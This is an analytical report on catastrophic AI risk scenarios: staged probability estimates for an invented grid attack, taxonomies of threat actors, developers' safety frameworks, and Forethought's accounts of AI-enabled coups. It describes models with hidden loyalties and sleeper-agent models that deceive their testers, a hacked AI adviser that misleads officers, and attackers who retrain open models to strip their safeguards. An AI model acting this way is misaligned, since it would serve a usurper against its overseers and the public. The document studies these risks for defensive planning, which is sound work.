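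Koessler and Schuett doubt that event trees and fault trees are enough on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because they reduce complicated causes to yes-or-no events and straight chains. They recommend brainstorming with a fishbone diagram, a simpler relative of the fault tree. The risk forms the head of the fish, categories of causes form the bones, and participants keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. For example, the hospitals ran out of fuel because their contracts covered three days, and the contracts covered three days because no earlier blackout had lasted longer. The fishbone diagram also handles feedback loops poorly, and it misses any cause whose category nobody thought to include.

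Working backward and working forward lead to different mistakes. Someone who works back from 4,000 deaths can easily invent a group with whatever skills the story needs. It makes sense to work back first to find several routes, then work forward along each one with a specific actor to see where that actor gets stuck. Koessler and Schuett also recommend the bow tie diagram, which can show both directions. It puts the causes on one side of the event and the consequences on the other, along with the measures that prevent the event or limit the damage.

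### Multiplying the stages

Each probability in the table is conditional. It gives the chance that the group completes a stage if it has completed all the earlier ones. The chance that one attempt causes a blackout of more than a week is the product of the four:

P(harm per attempt) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

At that rate, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. If a better model triples the chance of intrusion from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall probability also triples, to 0.003. But if the model helps only with preparation, it can at most double the overall probability, because preparation already succeeds half the time. In general, help with a single stage can multiply the overall probability by at most 1 divided by that stage's probability, which is 2 for preparation, 5 for concealment, and 10 for intrusion or disruption.

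When a model helps with several stages, the gains multiply. If it doubles the chance of success at each of the four stages, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, to 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016. Testers who look at one stage at a time would find four modest improvements and could easily miss the combined effect.

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the total, so the grid operator can choose the stage where a reduction is cheapest and most likely to last. That may not be the stage where the model helps the attacker most.

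The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If she splits concealment into four smaller steps and cautiously gives each a probability of 0.5, their product is about 0.06 instead of her earlier 0.2. The result falls by more than two thirds, although nothing about the group has changed.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one attempt. If a hundred groups each make an independent attempt with a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. A model that makes attacks cheaper can therefore raise the overall risk by increasing the number of attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

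A group may also be able to repeat one stage without starting again. With ten independent attempts at intrusion, its chance of getting in at least once rises from 0.1 to about 0.65, and the overall probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.0065. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a failure may alert the operator or teach the group something.

Stages can also depend on one another. Suppose one group in ten has found an expert, and only those groups get through the intrusion stage. The chance of staying hidden might be 0.2 across all groups but 0.8 for groups with an expert. The right number for concealment is then 0.8, because no other group gets that far, and the total is 0.004. The formula is still correct, but an analyst who asks specialists about each stage separately will probably collect the wrong numbers for it. A single AI model can link stages in the same way, because a group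 that has removed the model's safeguards for one task may have removed them for all.

The last problem is that a chain leaves out routes nobody listed. In the example, the chance that the group controls the grid in January is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Suppose it could also recruit a grid employee, with a 0.02 chance of gaining control that way. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03. Multiplied by the 0.1 for disruption, this gives about 0.003. Overlooking the employee therefore causes as large an error as getting the chance of intrusion wrong by a factor of three. Because other routes may exist, the product is only a minimum for the danger from that actor, even if every number in the chain is right.

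### Describing the pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) provides a framework for one part of this work, tracing the path from the model to the harm. Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Flowcharts then show where measures could be applied. Developers can limit the capability, operators can strengthen their defences, and others can limit the damage after an attack. Chin concludes that work on the model is necessary but not sufficient, because many of the causes are outside the developer's control.

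Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table compares Chin's entries for cyberattacks with the invented blackout.

| Dimension | Question | Chin on cyberattacks | The invented blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone want the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the model's abilities or its failures? | Abilities | Abilities |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems act? | Varies | People, with a model |
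| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or several that interact? | One | One, until two governments react |
| Linearity | Do causes form a straight chain? | Yes | Yes, until the troops move |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved in the activity? | Yes | No, it falls on households and patients |
| Order | Is the harm direct or indirect? | Direct | Deaths direct, risk of war indirect |

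Some of Chin's entries are hard to accept. Chin also classes chemical and biological weapons as harming only those involved, although such weapons kill bystanders. Chin lists more international conflict, an indirect effect, among the consequences of cyberattacks. The entries matter because Chin recommends traditional risk management for straight chains but whole-system analysis for feedback and cascades. A planner who accepted "straight chain" for the blackout would have no reason to study the crisis on the border.

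Chin gives each risk a historical parallel. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Neither came near the several million deaths that Chin counts as a catastrophe, so they show only that people can complete the early steps. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows one scenario among many and contains no probabilities. Chin also mentions state surveillance that helps an authoritarian regime, but only in one sentence and without a pathway.

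### Describing the attacker

Cybersecurity analysts already have standard lists of attack stages. The best known is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages so that defenders can interrupt any of them. These lists are based on past attacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, instead proposes a way to describe attackers who have not yet acted. The taxonomy is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, who must consider attackers before release because they cannot recall a model afterward.

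The taxonomy has six attributes with 29 tiers in total. An actor gets one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The invented separatists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Extends what the field thinks possible | Second of five: run their own copy of a model |
| Knowledge of the field of attack | None | Intuitive mastery | First or second of five |
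| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | 100 or more members, with institutional memory | Fourth of five: 30 to 100 members under a central command |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | Large permanent facilities | First of four |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Third of five, if the neighbouring state pays between $50,000 and $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Fourth of five: one to six months |

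Zhang bases the money tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks, Zhang uses records of how long terrorists planned. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these two measures cover different phases of an operation.

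Zhang argues that nobody can interpret a test of a model without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind. A lone microbiologist already has the knowledge, so a relevant test would measure whether the model helps them plan. For a small criminal gang that has money but knows little about its target, the test should measure whether the model provides that knowledge. A developer that called both attackers "moderately capable" might run the same test for each.

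The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, which is more than enough detail for insurgents and criminals. They work less well for states, because almost any government has more than 100 staff and $10 million, so a poor dictatorship and a superpower can both get the top tier for organisation and money. Zhang also deliberately leaves out identity and affiliation, and no attribute covers the actor's aim. A scenario writer has to add the aim and whether a state backs the group.

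The tiers are also easy to misapply. Zhang's own profile puts the microbiologist in the tier for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes this person as having little experience beyond consumer services. This difference matters a lot in a scenario because the developer could monitor this person only if they used its service.

### What developers have to write, and what they write

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission, requires developers that sign the Code to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. This requirement, Measure 2.2, is one sentence long and doesn't mention actors, stages or defenders. The Code does not prescribe the sample wording in METR's template.

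Later measures require somewhat more. Signatories must use the scenarios to model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and then estimate its probability and severity. But the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", so signatories don't have to multiply any numbers. They must also state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including the company's own employees and outsiders who don't work for a state.

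Chin lists four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The capture of a government is not on the list, but a developer could identify it as a further risk and would then have to produce a scenario for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's statement that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

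Many developers describe attackers in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Magic, a small American company, describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who has three months and $1 million of computing power. A tester could work from that description, but would have to decide what "low" means in "low-skilled actor", a phrase from Microsoft's framework.

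Meta's framework of 8 April 2026 describes several attackers for weapons of mass destruction, from small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. In it, Meta promises to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider what they could afford and which laboratories or materials they could access. For cyberattacks, Zhang found a description based on the work involved, with little about the attacker. It refers to something that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, but that someone could now find at much lower cost or in much less time. This is easier to test than a claim about skill, but a defender can't tell from it whether to expect a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

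Anthropic's frameworks of March and April 2026 distinguish people with a basic technical education from moderately resourced teams with expert support, but only for weapons. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic mapped actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model was becoming dangerous, then did similar work to design safeguards for the model in use. The comparison found no published safety framework at several other companies.

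Only one phrase in Zhang's collection, from Google DeepMind, names state actors, and none describes a government taking control of the developer itself. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, need such descriptions most but have mostly published none.

### How much detail to publish

A scenario must be detailed enough to test, but too much detail may help an attacker. Zhang makes the same point about tests of dangerous capabilities, where secrecy about test methods may keep harmful information from spreading but also prevents outsiders from checking or comparing the results.

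Critics and attackers mostly need different information, which limits the conflict. To dispute the 0.1 probability for intrusion, a critic needs to know how skilled the group is, how long it has, what the model adds and what evidence supports the number, but not how the group gets in. A writer can cut any detail whose removal would change neither a probability nor a defender's decision. The blackout table passes this test reasonably well, since a reader can dispute every row without learning anything about attacking a grid.

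But some details that fail the test are still dangerous. If the table named a real operator and showed that its staff rarely search for intruders, both the defender and the attacker would need that information. The usual answer is to write two versions. The Code does this on a large scale. Signatories give the EU's AI Office the full report on their model, including its risk modelling results, and publish summaries only "as necessary".

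Zhang proposes outside auditors and a public register with the dangerous details removed. Developers would record which attacker they are worried about before they know their test results, as medical researchers register trials in advance. This would prevent a developer from finding that its model helps experts and then claiming it had only been worried about beginners. Describing an attacker's budget and education does not help the attacker, so this part could be public from the start.

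Writing two versions of a scenario protects the public only if the people who read the full one are trustworthy, which is a problem in scenarios about captured governments. The dangerous part of such a scenario is the list of judges, officers and engineers whose refusal would stop a takeover, because a leader could use it to decide whom to replace first. The Code has a related weakness, because developers may withhold parts of their report from the AI Office if national security laws require it, and a captured government can write those laws.

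## How do scenarios treat hostile and captured governments?

The separatists in the blackout scenario need only a few dozen people. Taking over a country normally requires many more, because soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decrees and workers have to keep the economy running. Scenarios about captured governments describe what a leader could do if AI did this work instead. A foreign hostile state already has an army and a civil service, so scenarios about it usually start with how it gets a model.

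### The argument step by step

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research institute for AI strategy. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them may refuse.
2. AI could become good enough to replace these people, including soldiers.
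3. A leader or a developer could make the AI systems obey one person or a small group.
4. A small group could therefore seize power, and keep it, with little or no human support.

Unlike the claim about cooperation, which rests on history, the claim about replacement is a forecast that assumes AI will outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Whether the machines would obey one person depends on choices that developers, generals and legislators have yet to make.

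### How a few people could gain control of AI

Forethought names three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. "Loyal" here means only that a system's training makes it serve someone's interests.

Open loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's examples, military officials buy robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. Careful designers would also struggle with this, because someone must decide in advance whose reading the robots follow if a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an order is legal.

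A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Suppose a chief executive's AI workforce obeys only him. He tells it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors. A defence contractor then uses one of these models to design drones. The armed forces may test the drones thoroughly when they buy them, but by then anyone who could have seen the tampering will have left long ago, if there was anyone at all.

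Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought says the deception in current models is basic and easy to discover, but expects this to change. Auditors' ability to find a hidden loyalty may depend on what they are allowed to see. In an experiment Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not.

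Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more hopeful, arguing that defenders have structural advantages, although they still have work to do. One of his concerns is an attacker who tampers with training data, whereas Forethought worries most about the developer's own executives. The advantages that come from running the company would help defenders against an outside attacker, but they would help the attacker if that were the chief executive.

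One project may gain exclusive access to frontier AI if rising costs drive most developers out of the market, if it pulls ahead by using AI to do its research, or if a government merges the remaining projects. Exclusive access can also arise within a company. Managers may restrict a dangerous capability for good reasons, but if a chief executive or head of state demands an exemption, only the few people powerful enough to get one can still use it.

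### Three routes to power

Military coup plotters need control of enough armed force to take the capital and deter everyone else. If the army relies on autonomous weapons, the plotters could gain that control through the chain of command, a loyalty hidden in the weapons' AI, or hacking. Forethought also describes a coup without autonomous weapons, in which a small group hacks the AI adviser that most officers use so that it tells them all at once that the coup already has broad support.

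The plotters could also build a force of their own. A head of state might misuse defence procurement to equip a personal guard. In another of Forethought's cases, a company automates its workforce and builds a vast industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, then uses the drones against military and government leaders. Forethought considers this more plausible than an executive planning a secret army from the start.

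An elected leader can instead remove the checks on his power from within. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, and selectively, against opponents. It would also replace officials who might refuse an order or leak it.

In Forethought's fictional version of this route, the leader attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. From the outside, this would look much like the blackout in the opening section, with troops moving to the border. An analyst who starts a scenario by naming a foreign state as the attacker rules out this explanation.

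### The case of Dr Reeves

Forethought's most detailed fictional scenario begins in 2030, when the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will weaponise his technology and asks his AI adviser for a solution. It proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

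Security tests miss the change because no outside organisation has AI as capable as his. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that the project's AI has compromised. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The case is meant to show how the risk factors reinforce one another. Reeves can plant the hidden loyalty because his research workforce is openly loyal to him, and nobody finds it because he has exclusive access to the best AI. He seems to start without a plan to seize power. Forethought thinks many people would take power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing such opportunities could prevent many coups.

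*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe, so a scenario must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. The Reeves case explains why testers find nothing and why generals cannot countermand the robots, but not why Congress, the President and the project's own staff let one man replace his researchers with machines that obey only him. That replacement is probably the best point to intervene, because afterwards few people are left inside the project to report a problem. The story also ends before Reeves has to govern.

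### What research on ordinary coups suggests

Between 1950 and 2010, military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, mostly in countries that mixed democracy with autocracy and rarely in mature democracies. Leaders who dismantle checks on their power from within have had more success in established democracies, and Forethought cites Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples. History therefore offers much stronger precedent for an elected leader seizing power in a rich democracy than for a military coup there.

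Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarises in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, explains military coups as a coordination problem. On this account, officers don't want to shoot at one another and want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to work out what the others will do. Plotters seize the radio station and key buildings and make a believable announcement of victory, which becomes more credible if nobody contradicts it. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and watch whether anyone objects.

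A small example with invented numbers shows why beliefs matter so much. An officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If he thinks the chance of success is q, he should join when:

q − 3(1 − q) > 0, which means q > 0.75

If every officer thinks the coup has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, nobody joins and it fails. If a broadcast raises their estimate to 80 percent, they all join and it succeeds, even though their opinions of the government haven't changed.

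Singh's account complicates the claim that rulers have always needed broad cooperation. To seize power, plotters have mainly needed other soldiers to stay out of the way. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups could therefore take over some states long before AI. AI might make coups easier in countries where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, because plotters there could start with a force that obeys them regardless of what anyone expects.

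Davidson thinks plotters might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Programming robots to stand down whenever the authorities disagree is therefore dangerous, even though it seems cautious. Robots that reliably defended the lawful government would make a plot less likely to succeed. In the example, no officer would join if the robots kept the expected chance of success below 75 percent.

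Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. To escape that pressure, a ruler would have to automate much of the economy as well as part of the army. A scenario should therefore give separate dates for when AI could help someone seize a state and when it could help them hold it without public cooperation.

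### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion by starting with AI that can do almost anything. Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors depend on capabilities much more advanced than those of 2025. It replies that many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that this is likely enough to justify preparing. This is a reasonable case for planning, but it doesn't show that a coup is likely.

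In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin gives a low plausibility rating to "expansionist stable totalitarianism", in which one ideology imposes its values on the rest of humanity. He points out that totalitarian states are rare, though he says his ratings rest on intuition. A coup in one country would fall far short of this scenario, but Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Martin's doubt applies to that larger claim, because it requires world conquest as well as a coup, which is already hard to carry out.

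Rival AI companies might also keep one another in check. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but it expects the number of projects to fall and the leader's advantage to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to worry about leads. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path.

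When AI capability grows faster than exponentially, a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. For example, suppose a developer's capability equals 1 divided by the number of years left before some date, and company A is one year ahead of company B. When B has ten years left, A has nine, so A is about 11 percent more capable. When B has two years left, A has one, so A is twice as capable. With exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay the same. No real company could follow this formula to the end, because it reaches infinity, so the size of A's lead would depend on how long such growth could last. Competition between companies does little to stop a head of state who can buy AI from any of them and insist that it obey him.

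Armies may adopt AI too slowly for these scenarios to matter soon. Carnegie Endowment (2026) examines barriers that will slow the American military's use of AI and expects physical autonomous systems to be especially difficult. Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline* that laser-guided bombs were technically viable well before armed forces used them widely, but she contrasts AI with technologies that stalled this way.

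A Pentagon strategy issued in January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and lets a special board waive testing rules that are not set in statute, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication. The article warns that adoption will stay confined to a few offices if the department lacks the capacity to carry it out. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the department as moving aggressively to field AI. It considers the spread of AI into many kinds of military work a more urgent issue than full autonomy.

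Forethought replies that military competition will push armies to automate, and that a coup needs only part of an army. The barriers make a robot coup less likely in the near future, but they matter less for a coup through a hacked AI adviser. That route needs no physical automation, and Carnegie Endowment notes that AI is already spreading in decision support and intelligence analysis. Waiving tests could also make a hidden loyalty easier to miss.

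Courts and legislatures may also resist, but Forethought argues that antitrust cases and new laws often take years, while AI could advance quickly. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but expects some to survive because he couldn't remove them alone. It also argues that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to support limits now. This argument is more persuasive for a party that may soon lose an election than for a president who already controls the best AI.

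### Foreign hostile states

A foreign hostile state can steal a model, build its own, or pressure people who have access to one. The developer's security matters most in the theft scenario. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. She wants governments to have an emergency plan for theft, including diplomacy with whoever holds the stolen weights.

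The state could steal a model that the developer uses only internally, months before the public learns how capable it is. But the stolen weights don't come with the computing power to run the model at scale or the team that will train its successor. A scenario writer should therefore say how many copies the state can run and how soon a better model will make them obsolete. A stolen model may be good enough for years if the state needs it for one cyberattack, but to gain lasting military superiority the state has to keep stealing newer models or develop comparable ones itself.

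A state that trains its own models does not need access to anyone else's. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call for "complete self-reliance" in AI, and cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023. Safeguards built by American companies do not apply to a model that China trains for its own army, so other countries have to rely on defences, deterrence and agreements.

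Martin illustrates this kind of danger with a "60-Second War" scenario, in which the United States and China compete over Taiwan and advanced AI, and both build new weapons. A Chinese invasion then starts a war worse than a nuclear one. He rates war as moderately plausible and highly severe, and considers it the biggest threat of his categories. Only part of this is misuse, since much of the destruction could come from unintended escalation.

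A state can order developers on its own territory to cooperate. Abroad it has to work through individuals, as in the Centre for Future Generations' story of two blackmailed researchers, or through companies that need its market. It might also prefer tampering with a foreign model to stealing it, because the victim itself would then deploy the attacker's system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to a similar reason to hack an automated army, which is that a hacker might be able to use the enemy's weapons rather than only destroy them, as a bomb would.

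The assumptions differ from those for a captured government in ways that affect almost every defence.

| Question | Foreign hostile state | Captured government |
|---|---|---|
| How does it get a model? | It trains one, steals one or pressures insiders | It orders, buys or seizes one at home |
| Who can refuse? | The developer and the government that protects it | Judges, officials, soldiers and developers under its authority |
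| Is the act lawful? | Usually not in the victim's country | Often yes, or the leader can change the law |
| What does secrecy do? | It keeps the model from the attacker | It may hide the capture from the public |
| What may deter it? | Retaliation and sanctions | Prosecution or defeat at an election, while these remain possible |

Hostile foreign governments and domestic capture can call for opposite measures. A single government project with strict secrecy may protect a model better from foreign spies, but it gives a domestic faction one place to capture. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and sharing capabilities among several institutions. However, sharing can give more people access, which creates more potential targets for blackmail. An analyst who studies only one threat will probably recommend measures that worsen the other.

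Fear of a foreign state can also help someone capture a government. In several of Forethought's fictional cases, a leader cites a rival power to justify centralising AI or rushing its deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who assess foreign progress to be separate from those building the AI, so that the builders cannot exaggerate the competition to justify moving faster. This separation would also protect against a president who exaggerates the competition to gain power, but only if the assessors don't depend on him.

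### When the government is both responder and threat

Most crisis exercises give the government the job of responding. In a scenario about a captured government, this puts the attacker in charge of the response. If the players assume that ministers act in good faith, they leave out the threat the scenario is meant to examine.

Hastings-Woodhouse is one of the few planners to include an internal coup among the crises a government should prepare for. She considers a US government project to develop AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. A planning division would prepare for five crises: an American pause in development, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, theft of model weights, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. She wants the plans to be as operational as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. She suggests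 that responding to the coup may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

Several other parts of her proposal would make a coup harder:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at first, with more senior approval needed to extend the pause.
- Staff could report concerns through a representative who protects their anonymity.
- A civilian board, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each new stage of development by a supermajority.
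- Internal auditors would check whether the project followed its safety rules.

One template for the board is an existing nuclear safety body with up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, the largest party could not approve a new model alone.

This plan would give the President a reasonable chance of stopping someone like Reeves if he acted early. Once AI had replaced the technical staff, nobody would be left to halt the training run, and military intervention would fail if the army's systems were loyal to Reeves. The plan offers much less protection against the President. The planning division could be part of the Department of Defense, which answers to him. The board would judge whether a model is technically safe, and others would decide its strategic use, so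 a reliable model that helped a president rig an election could pass every check. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wider risk of concentrated power is outside her scope but deserves serious attention.

Forethought addresses the risk from the President more directly by proposing to divide control. Orders to military AI could pass through several officials, and judges might have a veto, so that no individual commands enough systems for a coup. Legislators and auditors would have their own access to strong AI. The armed forces would buy systems from several suppliers, which helps only if the suppliers are independent. If three contractors use the same company's AI to design their drones, all the drones could have the same hidden loyalty.

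As another check, Davidson suggests in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that developers could build AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of just obeying a president or chief executive. This would preserve some of the resistance that human staff now provide. But it would work poorly against a leader who changes the law first, and someone would still have to choose who receives the reports.

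Suppliers could write limits into their contracts, and Forethought notes that a government can't change such terms on its own. Emergency powers may weaken this protection. The US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and lets it control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks these powers might even allow a de facto ban on frontier training outside a government project, but says the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The contract's protection may therefore depend on courts that the leader is trying to control.

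An analyst can handle the problem by splitting "the government" into separate bodies and asking when each one would stop being able to act.

| Body | What it can do | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Block unlawful orders and seizures | Loyal judges, or officials who ignore rulings |
| Legislature | Withhold money, demand records, remove the leader | A loyal majority or a long state of emergency |
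| AI suppliers | Refuse uses that break the contract | Compulsory orders, or a single supplier for everything |
| Project staff | Halt training and report tampering | Replacement by AI |
| Armed forces | Refuse illegal orders | Weapons that obey the leader directly |

The president in the opening section removes checks by valid votes. A plan that relies on the constitutional court to save term limits would fail because he has already packed it, and the legislature wouldn't help because he has a large majority there. The analyst would have to find a response that works before the court changes, such as requiring the opposition's approval for new judges, or one that depends on other bodies, such as suppliers in another country.

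The exercise can also give each body its own player and keep the president's intentions secret. The supreme court's player might receive an emergency decree without knowing whether the cyberattack behind it was real. That player must either wait for proof, which may let a real emergency get worse, or accept the decree, which may make a false one permanent. The organiser can run the game once with an honest president and once with a dishonest one, then compare the harm each safeguard does in the first run with the harm it prevents in the second.

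## How do scenarios treat insurgent and terrorist groups?

Insurgent and terrorist groups have to rely on a customer account or a downloaded model, whereas a captured government can order a developer to hand over its best one. These groups also usually have little money and good reason to fear the police. A scenario about such a group has to explain how it gets a capable model and why it would use the model to cause a catastrophe. AI specialists have written mostly about access, and terrorism specialists mostly about what groups do with the tools they have. This difference in focus accounts for much of the disagreement between them.

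### The Harvard pre-mortem

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments may contribute to a terrorist attack carried out with AI. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two invented scenarios.

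In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that passes the thresholds in the American state laws, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. As stated there, the definition has no condition about human supervision, so the invented blackout would count even though the separatists directed the model themselves.

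Casper expects the model in such an attack to be either a closed one with poor safeguards or an open-weight one. The attacker would have to prompt a closed model in ways that get past its safeguards, but may be able to use an open-weight model as released, retrain it to remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. Casper says the largest platform for sharing models has about 15,000 altered copies, which is why the pre-mortem includes distributors as well as developers.

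He is fairly confident about closed models whose developers use every safeguard available. Such a developer limits what the model learns, for instance by leaving much hazardous biology out of the training data, and trains it to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The developer also monitors users' questions, the model's answers and the direction of each conversation, and watches for customers who keep returning to dangerous subjects. A developer that wants less risk has to accept a less useful model, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology too.

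Monitoring customers over time is useful because an attacker usually needs many answers. Suppose a monitor catches only one harmful request in ten, and an attacker needs fifty answers. If each request has an independent chance of being caught, the attacker has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of escaping notice. The true chance is higher because whatever hides one request may hide the others. Even a weak monitor can therefore be useful, but it offers no protection when the attacker runs the model on a private computer.

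Casper says developers have far fewer reliable safeguards for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators test such models after malicious retraining, as an attacker could retrain them. It also recommends preparing society for the risks, because open models will spread whatever any single developer does. But it warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate much power. A government that bans open weights to keep them from terrorists would therefore make the captures of power described in the previous section easier.

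Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". His reasoning is clearest for cyberattacks. He considers two closed models from 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, far better than people at persistent hacking, and he expects an open model to match them by around Christmas, given how far open models usually lag behind closed ones. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where researchers publish less and no major incident has occurred.

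This estimates when a capability will arrive, but an attack also requires a group that wants to use it and manages to organise itself around it. For decades, people have been able to do many terrible things that no terrorist group has chosen to do. Casper may still be right that dangerous AI capabilities that can exist eventually spread widely, and that "something's eventually going to happen" as a result.

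### Why terrorism specialists expect gradual change

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian focus on the choices that groups make. They expect extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They consider propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

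The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) explains why terrorist groups prefer methods that are simple, cheap and known to work. They work under pressure and with few resources, and trying something new takes time and exposes them to surveillance and infiltration. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Groups do innovate, as the Islamic State did with social media and Hezbollah with drones, but they usually adapt existing technology.

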